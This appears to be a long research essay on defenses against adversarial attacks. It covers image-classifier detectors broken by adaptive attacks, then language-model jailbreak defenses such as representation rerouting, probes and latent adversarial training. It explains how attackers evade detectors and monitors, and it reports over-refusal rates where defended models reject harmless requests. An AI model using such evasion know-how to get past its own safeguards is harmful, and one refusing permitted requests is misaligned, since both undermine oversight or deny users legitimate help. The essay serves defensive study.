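By 2017 researchers had repeatedly failed to make networks classify adversarial images correctly, and some tried to detect and reject the images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Most used the pixels or the network's outputs, but three used hidden layers. Carlini and Wagner first ran a strong attack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. If the detector withstood this attack even partly, they designed another to fool both the classifier and the detector.

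| Detector | What it reads | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector network | Activations at an early layer | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images | Evaded it with changes 34% larger, still invisible |
| Chain of linear classifiers | Main directions of variation at each convolutional layer | First classifier caught 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | Not tested |
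| Kernel density | Closeness to training images at the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it on MNIST with changes 86% larger, which people begin to notice |

Jan Hendrik Metzen and three colleagues built the detector network. It caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but a better attack alone lowered that to 81 percent. The chain of classifiers rejected an image if any one of them flagged it, so false alarms added up and the chain rejected 98 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The kernel density defense assumes that an attacked image lies far from the training images that share its new label. But on CIFAR-10, 80 percent of the attacked images looked more typical than the originals.

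To defeat the detector network, Carlini and Wagner treated "attacked" as an eleventh class. Let Z₁ to Z₁₀ be the classifier's logits for its ten labels, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. They gave the extra class the logit

Z₁₁ = (D + 1) · (largest of Z₁ to Z₁₀).

If the largest ordinary logit is positive, the eleventh class has the highest logit when D is positive, and an ordinary class does when D is negative. Any standard attack that makes this combined network output "truck" therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a similar one on different data and attack that. The resulting images evaded the real detector 84 percent of the time, or 98 percent with somewhat larger changes.

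Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious form of the combined function often made a detector look much stronger than it was, because the attack's search got stuck.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew about it. The most resistant one switched off neurons at random and measured how much the network's answers varied. Attackers had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade it, but people still could not see the changes.

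The developers of these detectors had found real differences between attacked and ordinary images, but mistook them for properties of adversarial examples in general. For example, one detector that worked on pixels relied on a pattern that appeared in attacked MNIST digits but not in ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the border of the picture, which is almost always blank in MNIST and which the attacks had slightly brightened. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the difference did not exist in CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

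### A detector based on dimension

A year later, *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a subtler property, the local dimension of the data around a point. If points are scattered evenly over a sheet of paper, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them makes it hold four times as many points, because the sheet has two dimensions. In a room, which has three, a sphere with twice the radius holds eight times as many. The local dimension can therefore be worked out from how fast the number of neighbors grows with the radius, even when nobody knows the shape on which the points lie.

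The detector applies this to representations. At each layer it takes the distances r₁ to r_k from an image's representation to its k nearest neighbors in a sample of ordinary images, and estimates

LID(x) = −1 / [average of ln(r_i / r_k) over the k neighbors].

If nearly all the neighbors are about as far away as the farthest one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have large estimates because ordinary images lie near a surface of fairly low dimension, and an attack, which may change every pixel, can push an image off that surface in many directions.

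Their detector combined the estimates from all layers, 26 of them for the CIFAR-10 network. Even for the strongest attack they tried, it ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary or merely noisy one 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for the best earlier detector they tested. A version trained only on the fast gradient sign method still reached 93.3 percent on the strongest attack, which seemed to show that different attacks leave the same trace.

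Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalized a high dimension estimate. It failed on all 1,000 images, on all three datasets. Athalye and colleagues saw this as a warning sign, because the attack had no limit on how much it could change the image. They found that the gradient was misleading. It shows how to move the image relative to its current nearest neighbors, but those neighbors change as the image moves.

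Athalye and colleagues didn't need to repair that attack. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes. They ignored the detector and let the attack continue until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. The detector then passed 97 percent of the attacked images as ordinary, compared with 98 percent of unaltered images. The remaining accuracy was 5 percent in their main results and 2 percent, at half the usual budget, in an appendix. The extra steps had probably moved the images into regions where images of the wrong class lie, so their neighborhoods looked normal. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the dimension estimate was also ineffective on adversarial examples computed on a different network.

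The detector had not been proposed as a defense, but a reader might have found it persuasive as one. It had a geometric explanation, it detected attacks that were absent from its training, and an adaptive attack against it had failed.

### A vote among the layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a probe at each layer of a large image classifier to predict the label from that layer alone. When an attack made the whole network classify a dog as a car, the probes at most layers still predicted "dog", and only those at the last few layers were fooled. This resembles the result for the early layers in the car-and-dog experiment. Attacks on early or middle layers also fooled mainly the probes near the targeted layer. So they had the layers vote, hoping that an attacker would have to fool many of them at once.

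With a plain average of the votes, one layer's extreme score could determine the result. Their rule, CrossMax, first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class. The defense also feeds the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, their best models without adversarial training kept about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 model on the public leaderboard had 42.67 percent.

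There was another encouraging sign. Attacks on the defended network produced changes that looked to people like the intended wrong class, as attacks on robust networks often do. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless found severe gradient masking. They retrained the defense from its public code, which gave a somewhat weaker CIFAR-10 model than the best one in the original paper, and improved the attack step by step:

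| Attack | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 ordinary gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with CrossMax replaced by an average during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

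Replacing CrossMax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than any other improvement over AutoAttack, and it is also the most informative about the idea behind the defense. Zhang and colleagues searched for images that fooled the simple average of the layers' votes, and many of those images also fooled the real defense. The probes had kept classifying the image as a dog because the earlier attacks were not designed to change what the middle layers represented. An attack that targeted those layers could usually change enough of them within the same budget. The defense did keep a little robustness. Its 14 percent accuracy is well above chance among 100 classes, but it is about a third of what the best adversarially trained model achieved.

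The first version of this refutation wrongly put the remaining accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how a failed attempt to reproduce this result uncovered a bug in the attack code. The attack ran in rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original. The total change was therefore about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The corrected paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the changes as ten times too large, a size at which they are plainly visible.

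The first attack therefore fell outside the threat model, and even these experienced attackers had not noticed. Correcting it raised the defense's remaining accuracy from almost zero to between 11 and 14 percent, still much lower than claimed. In a preliminary test, Fort measured more than 20 percent for a larger model on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and test them with a separate program, a precaution that would also suit attacks on language models.

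### Signs of an attack and signs of harmful content

These defenses checked images for signs of tampering, such as odd activations, unusual dimensionality or disagreement between layers. An attacker who wants a network to classify a dog as a car doesn't need any of these signs, and can make the image's hidden states look ordinary while still causing the misclassification.

The newer defenses for language models look for harmful content instead. To get past a detector of either kind, an attacker needs an input x that meets two conditions:

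the model gives the output the attacker wants, and D(h(x)) stays below the alarm threshold.

If D measures tampering, the two conditions are largely unrelated, and the image experiments show that many inputs meet both. But no input could meet both if D measured harmful content perfectly, because removing the content from the hidden states would also remove it from the answer. The failure of the image detectors therefore doesn't show that a detector of harmful content must fail.

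The car-and-dog experiment helps show why. The attacker only had to give the car a dog's representation, because the later layers worked from that representation and answered "dog". If a jailbreak gave a request for explosives exactly the same representation in a language model as a request for a cake recipe, the model would presumably answer with a cake recipe. A jailbreak attacker therefore has to hide the harmful content from the detector while leaving it available to the rest of the model.

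Attackers may be able to evade a detector that reads hidden states and still get the output they want, as they did with the detector network of Metzen and his colleagues. That detector read activations that the classifier also used, yet attackers found images that the classifier labeled as they wanted and the detector did not flag. A detector responds to some features of a hidden state, while the rest of the network can use others. The same could happen with harmful content if a model can write a forbidden answer from states that the detector never learned to recognize. The precedent applies most directly to probes, which also only read hidden states. It is less relevant to representation rerouting, which retrains the model so that the harmful states no longer work as before.

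## How representation-level defenses for language models work

The defender's third premise is that examples of harmful output are enough to disable harmful states. Whether it holds depends on how the training works. Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training are two training methods, while probes monitor a model without retraining it.

### Two collections of text

For representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues started with a finished chat model and two collections of text. The circuit breaker set is meant to put the model into the states that lead to harmful output. To build it, they had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used for testing. The retain set contains text the model should keep processing as before, such as ordinary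 conversations from the UltraChat collection and examples from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

When a model that already refuses harmful requests reads a request for explosives, it begins to form a refusal and may never enter the states that the training should disable. Deleting the request and keeping the harmful answer avoids this, because the model then has no request to refuse. Zou and colleagues also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing tendency to refuse.

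Both steps made a difference for Llama-3-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model. Adding the text that gets past the refusals lowered the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8 percent to 2.5 percent. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered the rate further, to 0.6 percent, but also made the model less capable. The other model in the study, Mistral-7B, had no refusal training to protect, so both steps were skipped for it.

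When an example in the circuit breaker set still includes the request, training acts on both the request and the answer, so "harmful output alone" is a slight simplification.

### How rerouting changes a state

The training uses two copies of the model, one that stays fixed and one that changes. Both read the same text. Let h be the state in the fixed copy and h′ the state in the changing copy, at the same layer and token. For text from the circuit breaker set, the loss is

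rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), with cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (|h| |h′|).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a state consists of only two numbers and the original state is (3, 4). Before training the two copies agree, so the cosine is 1 and the loss is at its maximum. If the new state is (5, 0), the cosine is

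(3·5 + 4·0) / (5·5) = 0.6,

and the loss still penalizes it. If the new state is (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the penalty is gone. The opposite state, (−3, −4), has a cosine of −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the training gains nothing by pushing beyond a right angle. Length doesn't matter either: (400, −300) does as well as (4, −3).

Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which makes them nearly perpendicular, so training can move a harmful state in a huge number of directions unlike its original one.

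For text from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance |h′ − h|. Here a move from (3, 4) to (5, 0) costs √20, or about 4.5, and only an unchanged state costs nothing. The total loss at step t of T is

α(1 − t/2T) · (rerouting loss) + α(t/2T) · (retain loss),

where α is a constant, 10 for Llama-3-8B. The weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. The training first disrupts the harmful states, and then pays more and more attention to keeping everything else in place. It took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

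The rerouting loss has no term for the text the model writes. In principle, training could satisfy the loss by rotating every harmful state by the same right angle, which would preserve all the information. The method presumably works in practice because Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and left all layers after the 20th unchanged, so those later layers receive states unlike any they learned to turn into text.

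Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. When the original and retrained copies of Llama-3-8B processed the opening of a harmful answer, their states hardly differed at layer 5, but the cosine similarity between them dropped sharply from layer 10 onward. The vectors also often became much longer, although the loss doesn't control length. Under attack, the retrained model commonly begins a harmful answer, then produces meaningless text before giving any useful information.

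The paper also tests other destinations for the harmful states, including the one used by RMU, an earlier method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. RMU sends all the harmful states toward one fixed random direction. Training with this loss failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. It worked on Mistral-7B, where attacks succeeded 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 7.0 percent for rerouting, but the model's conversation score fell to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for rerouting.

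The loss alone can't guarantee that the method is "attack-agnostic", as Zou and colleagues describe it. Let h(p, r) be the model's states while it processes an answer r after a prompt p. Training changes h(p, r) when p is a plain request or is missing. A jailbreak p* leads to the states h(p*, r), which the loss constrains only if they resemble the states in the training set. The third premise therefore depends on the second, that harmful output requires much the same states whatever the attack.

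### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the retrained models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions: plain requests and nine kinds of attack. They used a language model to judge the answers and checked its judgments by hand. The table gives attack success rates for some of the conditions, followed by two measures of general ability. The adversarially trained Mistral model comes from earlier work and was trained specifically against GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks that uses the model's gradients.

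| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Attack on input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Attack on hidden states | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
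| Conversation score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Knowledge and reasoning score | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

The comparison with the adversarially trained model is the best evidence for the third premise. That model did better than rerouting on GCG, the attack used in its training, but much worse on most of the others. Rerouting used none of these attacks in training, yet it lowered the success rate of all of them with almost no loss of general ability. Its weakest result was against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, which still succeeded 23.3 percent of the time on Mistral-7B.

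The attack on input embeddings replaces words with vectors that need not correspond to any word. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong attacker, so its low success rates of 9.6 and 15.7 percent looked remarkable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) soon argued that these results overstated the model's robustness. Zou and colleagues had also used static attacks to help choose the training settings, which is the practice skeptics criticize.

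The method also worked on a model that takes images as well as text. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit in attacks on image classifiers. This attack drew harmful answers to 91.0 percent of 133 requests from the original model and 14.3 percent from the rerouted one. In a test of AI agents, the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with a call to a particular software function. Rerouting reduced the share of harmful requests that the model carried out from 82 to 14 percent.

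Zou and colleagues limit their claims to content that a model should never produce, whoever asks. Their method does not protect a vision-language model used as an image classifier, because an attacker there only wants a wrong label, and no label is harmful in itself. They also worked only with single-turn conversations, in which the user makes one request and gets one answer. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that the protection carries over poorly to attacks spread over several turns.

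Another drawback is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. On 500 such requests from real users, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent and Mistral-7B's from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. Most of these requests were easy cases, and later tests with more sensitive questions found much higher rates. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) still describes rerouting as a surprisingly strong defense but lists over-refusal as its weakness.

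### Changes to the rerouting loss

The two-number example shows one possible cause of over-refusal. The rerouting loss doesn't penalize moving a harmful state to (4, −3), even if a harmless question about drugs or weapons already has its state there. The retain loss protects the harmless question only if the retain set contains something similar.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, address this directly. They collect borderline questions, such as one about the harmful effects of methamphetamine on the body, and add a third loss that separates them from the harmful examples. Because their training turns most harmful states into refusal states, this loss acts on refusals:

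separation loss = ReLU(cos(state of a refusal, state of a borderline answer)).

It falls to zero when the two are at right angles. X-Boundary also puts the borderline questions into the retain set. Lu and colleagues trained models with plain rerouting and with X-Boundary on multi-turn harmful conversations, then ran multi-turn attacks on them. The table shows the success rate of one of these attacks, ActorAttack, and the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

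| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5% | 8.0% |
| | Rerouting | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0% | 1.7% |
| | Rerouting | 15.5% | 34.0% |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| | Rerouting | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0% | 10.3% |

X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals with very little loss of protection. The improvement was smaller on another set of borderline questions, where Llama-3-8B refused 13.7 percent before training, 52.0 percent after rerouting and 28.7 percent after X-Boundary. Lu and colleagues point out that the high refusal rates also cast doubt on the attack success rates, because a model that refuses a large share of all requests will refuse many attacks too.

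Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the cosine with plain distance. Their method, RepBend, minimizes

Training minimizes this loss, where α, β and γ are weights:

½|change in safe states| − α|change in unsafe states| − β(similarity among the new states for unsafe requests) + γ(change in word probabilities on safe text)

Minimizing it keeps the model's internal states and word probabilities on safe text close to the originals, while moving its states for unsafe requests away from the originals and making them more alike.

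Because of the minus sign in front of α, training pushes unsafe states far from where they were. The β term draws the responses to unsafe requests together, so that the model gives a consistent refusal instead of random text. The γ term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the old ones. Yousefpour and colleagues report that the method reduces attack success by up to 95 percent and does better on average than rerouting across five black-box and three white-box attacks.

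A loss that rewards distance, unlike one based on the cosine, has no lower limit, so someone has to decide when to stop training. For example, if the original state is (3, 4), the states (4, −3) and (40, −30) are both at right angles to it, but their distances from it are about 7.1 and 50. Rerouting's loss is the same for both, while RepBend's is lower for the second and would be lower still for a state ten times farther away. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested the published RepBend version of Llama-3-8B and found that its accuracy on school mathematics problems had dropped from 75 to 49 percent. The rerouted model still scored 75 percent.

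Simko and colleagues use relative distances instead. For harmful text their loss is

ReLU(d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m),

where d is a distance, c is the average of the new harmful states and m is a fixed margin. If h′ is 2 away from the average and 7.1 away from its old position, and the margin is 1, the result is 2 − 7.1 + 1 = −4.1, which ReLU turns into zero. The state is then far enough away and the push stops. A matching loss for harmless text keeps it near its old states and away from c, which neither rerouting nor RepBend does explicitly. On Llama-3-8B, none of 80 GCG attacks succeeded against this defense, and the mathematics score fell by only one point. The same method left Mistral-7B more vulnerable, and Simko and colleagues do not claim that it would stop every attack on hidden states.

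### Probes that check every token

Zou and colleagues also tested whether reading the states would be enough. They trained probes on the same two collections of text to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. A linear probe gives each token t of the answer a score

D_t = w·h_t + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If any token's score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the model and shows a refusal instead. They also trained a slightly larger probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers.

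A probe that checks every token has many chances to catch a harmful answer, but also many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 5,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 300-token answer is 1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰, or about 6 percent. Zou and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the level of whole conversations, so that the probes rejected about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

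At that setting, the average attack success rate over five conditions was as follows:

| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing training | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The neural-network probe performed almost as well as rerouting, and on Mistral-7B it did better against handwritten jailbreaks and attacks on input embeddings. This is a good result for a method that doesn't change the model's weights and so can harm its abilities only through false alarms.

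However, the attackers did not know about the probes, so they used GCG and embedding attacks only to make the model comply, not to lower D_t. Some image detectors had also looked good against attackers who did not know about them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. They attribute the good results here to continuous monitoring, since an attacker would have to keep the score low for the whole answer, but their experiment could not test that explanation.

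Probes and rerouting can work together. Rerouting changes the model's states abruptly, so a probe could detect the change and trigger a clear message in place of the garbled text. *NeuroArmor* (2026) also combines monitoring with intervention. It creates safe variants of each prompt and compares the model's states on the real prompt with its states on those variants. If the difference is large, the system steers the model toward the safe states. The paper reports fewer successful attacks but continued trouble with borderline harmless prompts, and it calls for broader tests, including adaptive ones, before anyone relies on the system.

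### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is the closest counterpart for language models to adversarial training, the one approach that largely held up in the 2018 study of image defenses. Searching for worst-case text at every training step is slow, so latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden states instead. Because hidden states, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, it can use the gradient methods from image classification.

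Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into two parts. The part f turns an input x into hidden states at some layer, and the part g turns those states into an output. Training then looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

This is the formula that Madry and his colleagues used for images, except that the simulated attacker adds the worst-case change δ to the hidden states f(x) instead of the input x.

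Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that nobody had found yet, not against an attacker who can change the model's internal states. Their simulated attacker can produce hidden states that a real attacker could not produce with any input. A model that behaves well even in those states may also behave well on inputs that the developers never thought of.

Their results were encouraging but uneven. On an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1 percent. They also tried to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training, from the language model Llama-2-7B. Latent adversarial training did better with one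 collection of training text and worse with the other, and in some runs the training made the trojans more entrenched. They did not test the method against jailbreaks, and they found that its results were sensitive to the choice of layer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the simulated attacker a definite goal. For each harmful request they prepared a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for a change that makes ỹ likely, and the defender trains the model to give y despite the change. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, writes the contest as a single formula:

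min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ].

Suppose the model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.01. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability, the expression in brackets is 0.1 − 4.6 = −4.5. The attacker then shifts the hidden states until the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, which raises the expression to 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8. Training then changes the weights to lower the expression under the same shift.

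Sheshadri and colleagues shifted the hidden states at four layers spread through the network, but only at the request's tokens. They combined this with ordinary refusal training and with adversarial training on the input embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of GCG was 19.7 percent before any training, 3.9 percent after refusal training alone and 0.9 percent after the full combination. For an attack that starts the model's response with the opening words of a harmful answer, the rates were 48.8, 13.5 and 6.8 percent. Refusal training accounts for most of the reduction on these two attacks. The Llama-3 experiment does not separate the contribution of the hidden layers from that of the embeddings. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

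On Llama-2-7B, the combination did at least as well on all measures but one as the adversarial training method used for the Mistral model in Zou and colleagues' comparison. It also needed more than 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand. But they estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successful had failed, so the attacks' true success rates may be lower than reported.

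They also used latent adversarial training to help models forget dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, then tried to bring the knowledge back by retraining the models repeatedly on two examples. On average, this recovered 74.7 percent of the lost performance in models trained without the method and 59.9 percent in models trained with it. The method made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there. These experiments offer much better evidence that the method can disable a harmful state than that it can delete what a model knows.

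In adversarial training for images, the limit ε on changes during training is the same as the limit in the threat model, so a defense trained on changes of up to 8/255 can be tested against attacks of that size. In latent adversarial training, ε limits how far a hidden state may move, but a jailbreak can change the prompt by any amount. It may move the state much farther than ε, or at layers and tokens that the simulated attacker left alone. Casper and colleagues found the size of the hidden change hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. Latent adversarial training therefore uses the procedure of adversarial training for images without giving a similarly precise claim to test.

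Later work shows both the method's strengths and this gap. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three models with the targeted version and ran seven kinds of attack, scoring the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for fully harmful. The average score fell from 15.7 to 6.6 on Llama-3-8B, from 29.4 to 10.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.8 to 12.7 on Mistral-7B. But the score for an attack that disguises requests as computer code fell only from 22.3 to 19.2 on Llama-3-8B, with similarly small drops on the other two models. Over-refusal also rose. Llama-3-8B refused 38.4 percent of harmless but sensitive questions after retraining, up from 10.0 percent.

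Chen and colleagues blame the narrow range of simulated attacks. Each attack pushes the model toward a single prepared answer, so the model trains repeatedly on similar failures. Their own version searches for many changes to the hidden states at once, without prepared harmful answers, and favors changes with strong but dissimilar effects, such as replies in code, in other languages or in an assumed role. This lowered the code attack's score to between 6.3 and 8.9 on the three models, and Llama-3-8B refused 19.5 percent of the sensitive questions. The 64 most dissimilar changes protected Qwen2.5-7B as well as the full set of 512, while a single targeted change did clearly worse. Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity, although Chen and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and used their own training data for the older method.

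Other successors try to make training more efficient. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It trains on general personality traits instead of harmful requests and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the resources needed for both the simulated attack and the update to the model. Simko and colleagues combined the two families of defense by inserting a small attack network at a random layer during training, which produced harmful states that plain requests would not reach, and applying their own version of rerouting to those states. Under attacks on the input embeddings, one judge found harmful answers to 12.2 percent of requests without this addition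 and 4.9 percent with it. A second judge, which Simko and colleagues consider too quick to call an answer harmful, found 65.9 percent without it and 75.6 percent with it, so whether the addition appears to help depends on the judge.

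## A wrong label and a forbidden output are different targets

Rerouting and probes both learn from examples of harmful output. That makes sense only if the defender's first premise is right, and forbidden outputs stay the same whatever the input. For image classifiers the premise is false. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels correctly with 88 percent confidence. After a change too small to see, the classifier answers "guacamole" with 99 percent confidence. The attacker's problem was to

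find δ such that |δ| ≤ ε and c(x + δ) is in W(x),

where W(x) is the set of wrong labels for the picture x. For the cat, W(x) contains "guacamole". For a picture of guacamole, it contains "cat" instead.

For a jailbreak, let M(p) be the model's answer to the prompt p, and let B be the set of forbidden outputs. The attacker's problem is to

find any p such that M(p) is in B.

W depends on x, but B does not depend on p.

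The limit ε keeps the original label correct. A target that does not depend on the input needs no such limit, so a defender with a fixed target faces an attacker who can choose any input. Zou and colleagues see the target's independence from the input as the defender's main advantage. Rando and colleagues agree that the target is independent of the input, but they count this among the things that make jailbreaks harder to study.

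### What the defender gains

A defender who can recognize every member of B can block them all, whatever the prompt, by checking each answer and replacing it with a refusal if it belongs to B. Image classifiers have no equivalent filter, because checking whether the label "guacamole" is wrong requires knowing what the picture shows, which is the task the classifier has just failed.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested this with an unambiguous definition, under which an output is forbidden if and only if it contains the word "purple". They asked three open language models, each with about seven billion parameters, questions that invite the word, such as what color red and blue make. Before training, the models avoided the word in only 11 to 15 percent of their answers. After training on pairs of good and bad answers,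 they avoided it every time.

Then Kim and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG, a gradient-based search for jailbreaks, and the models avoided the word at most 3.5 percent of the time. Further training on examples of the attack restored the rate to 100 percent against new examples of the same kind, but rerunning the search on the retrained models cut the rate to between 0 and 8.7 percent. Three defenses that screened or rewrote the prompt did little better against adaptive attacks; the best reached 37.5 percent. Checking the output for "purple" with a filter enforces the rule perfectly.

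A fixed, exactly defined target is therefore not enough to make a model robust. It helped the filter, which checks for the target directly, but did almost nothing for models that had only learned to avoid it. Kim and colleagues did not test a representation-level defense. Rerouting retrains the model, as the failed defenses did, but it is also a little like a filter because it acts on states that are supposed to accompany every harmful output. The more reliably those states appear, the closer the resemblance.

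A language model also has more acceptable responses to an attack than an image classifier does. The classifier must still find the one right label, while the language model only has to avoid outputs in B and may refuse or write nonsense. Zou and colleagues use this freedom when they steer harmful states toward incoherent text. But the image detectors of 2017 could also reject an input, and attackers still evaded them. Refusing a harmless request is also still a failure, though a safe one.

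A third advantage for the defense is that it can interrupt the model at any token. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so at each token, an attack would survive a 300-token answer only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent of the time. But the chances are probably not independent, since a prompt that gets the first harmful sentence past the defense may well get the next one past it too. If it always did, 300 checks would stop no more attacks than one check.

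Carlini suggests that text may be easier to defend because an image has a million continuous values, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens. This comparison depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the attacker can choose among about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. A thousand tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. An attacker on text therefore has plenty of inputs to try, but makes fewer separate choices, and those choices are discrete. If the model also accepts images, the attacker has continuous inputs again.

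### What the attacker gains

The limit ε kept the cat looking like a cat, and it also gave researchers a common test for defenses. Passing the test did not mean a classifier was secure in general, but failing it was enough to reject a claim, and researchers could compare two defenses under the same limit. Some researchers proved mathematically that certain classifiers were robust within the limit. Rando and colleagues see little hope of anything similar for language models while attackers can write whatever they like.

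Attackers with access to the weights can also retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would be pointless against an image classifier, because anyone can make a classifier worse by retraining it. But a jailbreak attacker may not mind if the model gets worse at everything else, as long as it outputs the harmful information.

The lack of a formal definition of B also helps the attacker. Carlini says he does not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, which is partly why he expects defenses for text to be so hard to check. Rando and colleagues note that a person without expert knowledge also has trouble judging whether bomb instructions would work.

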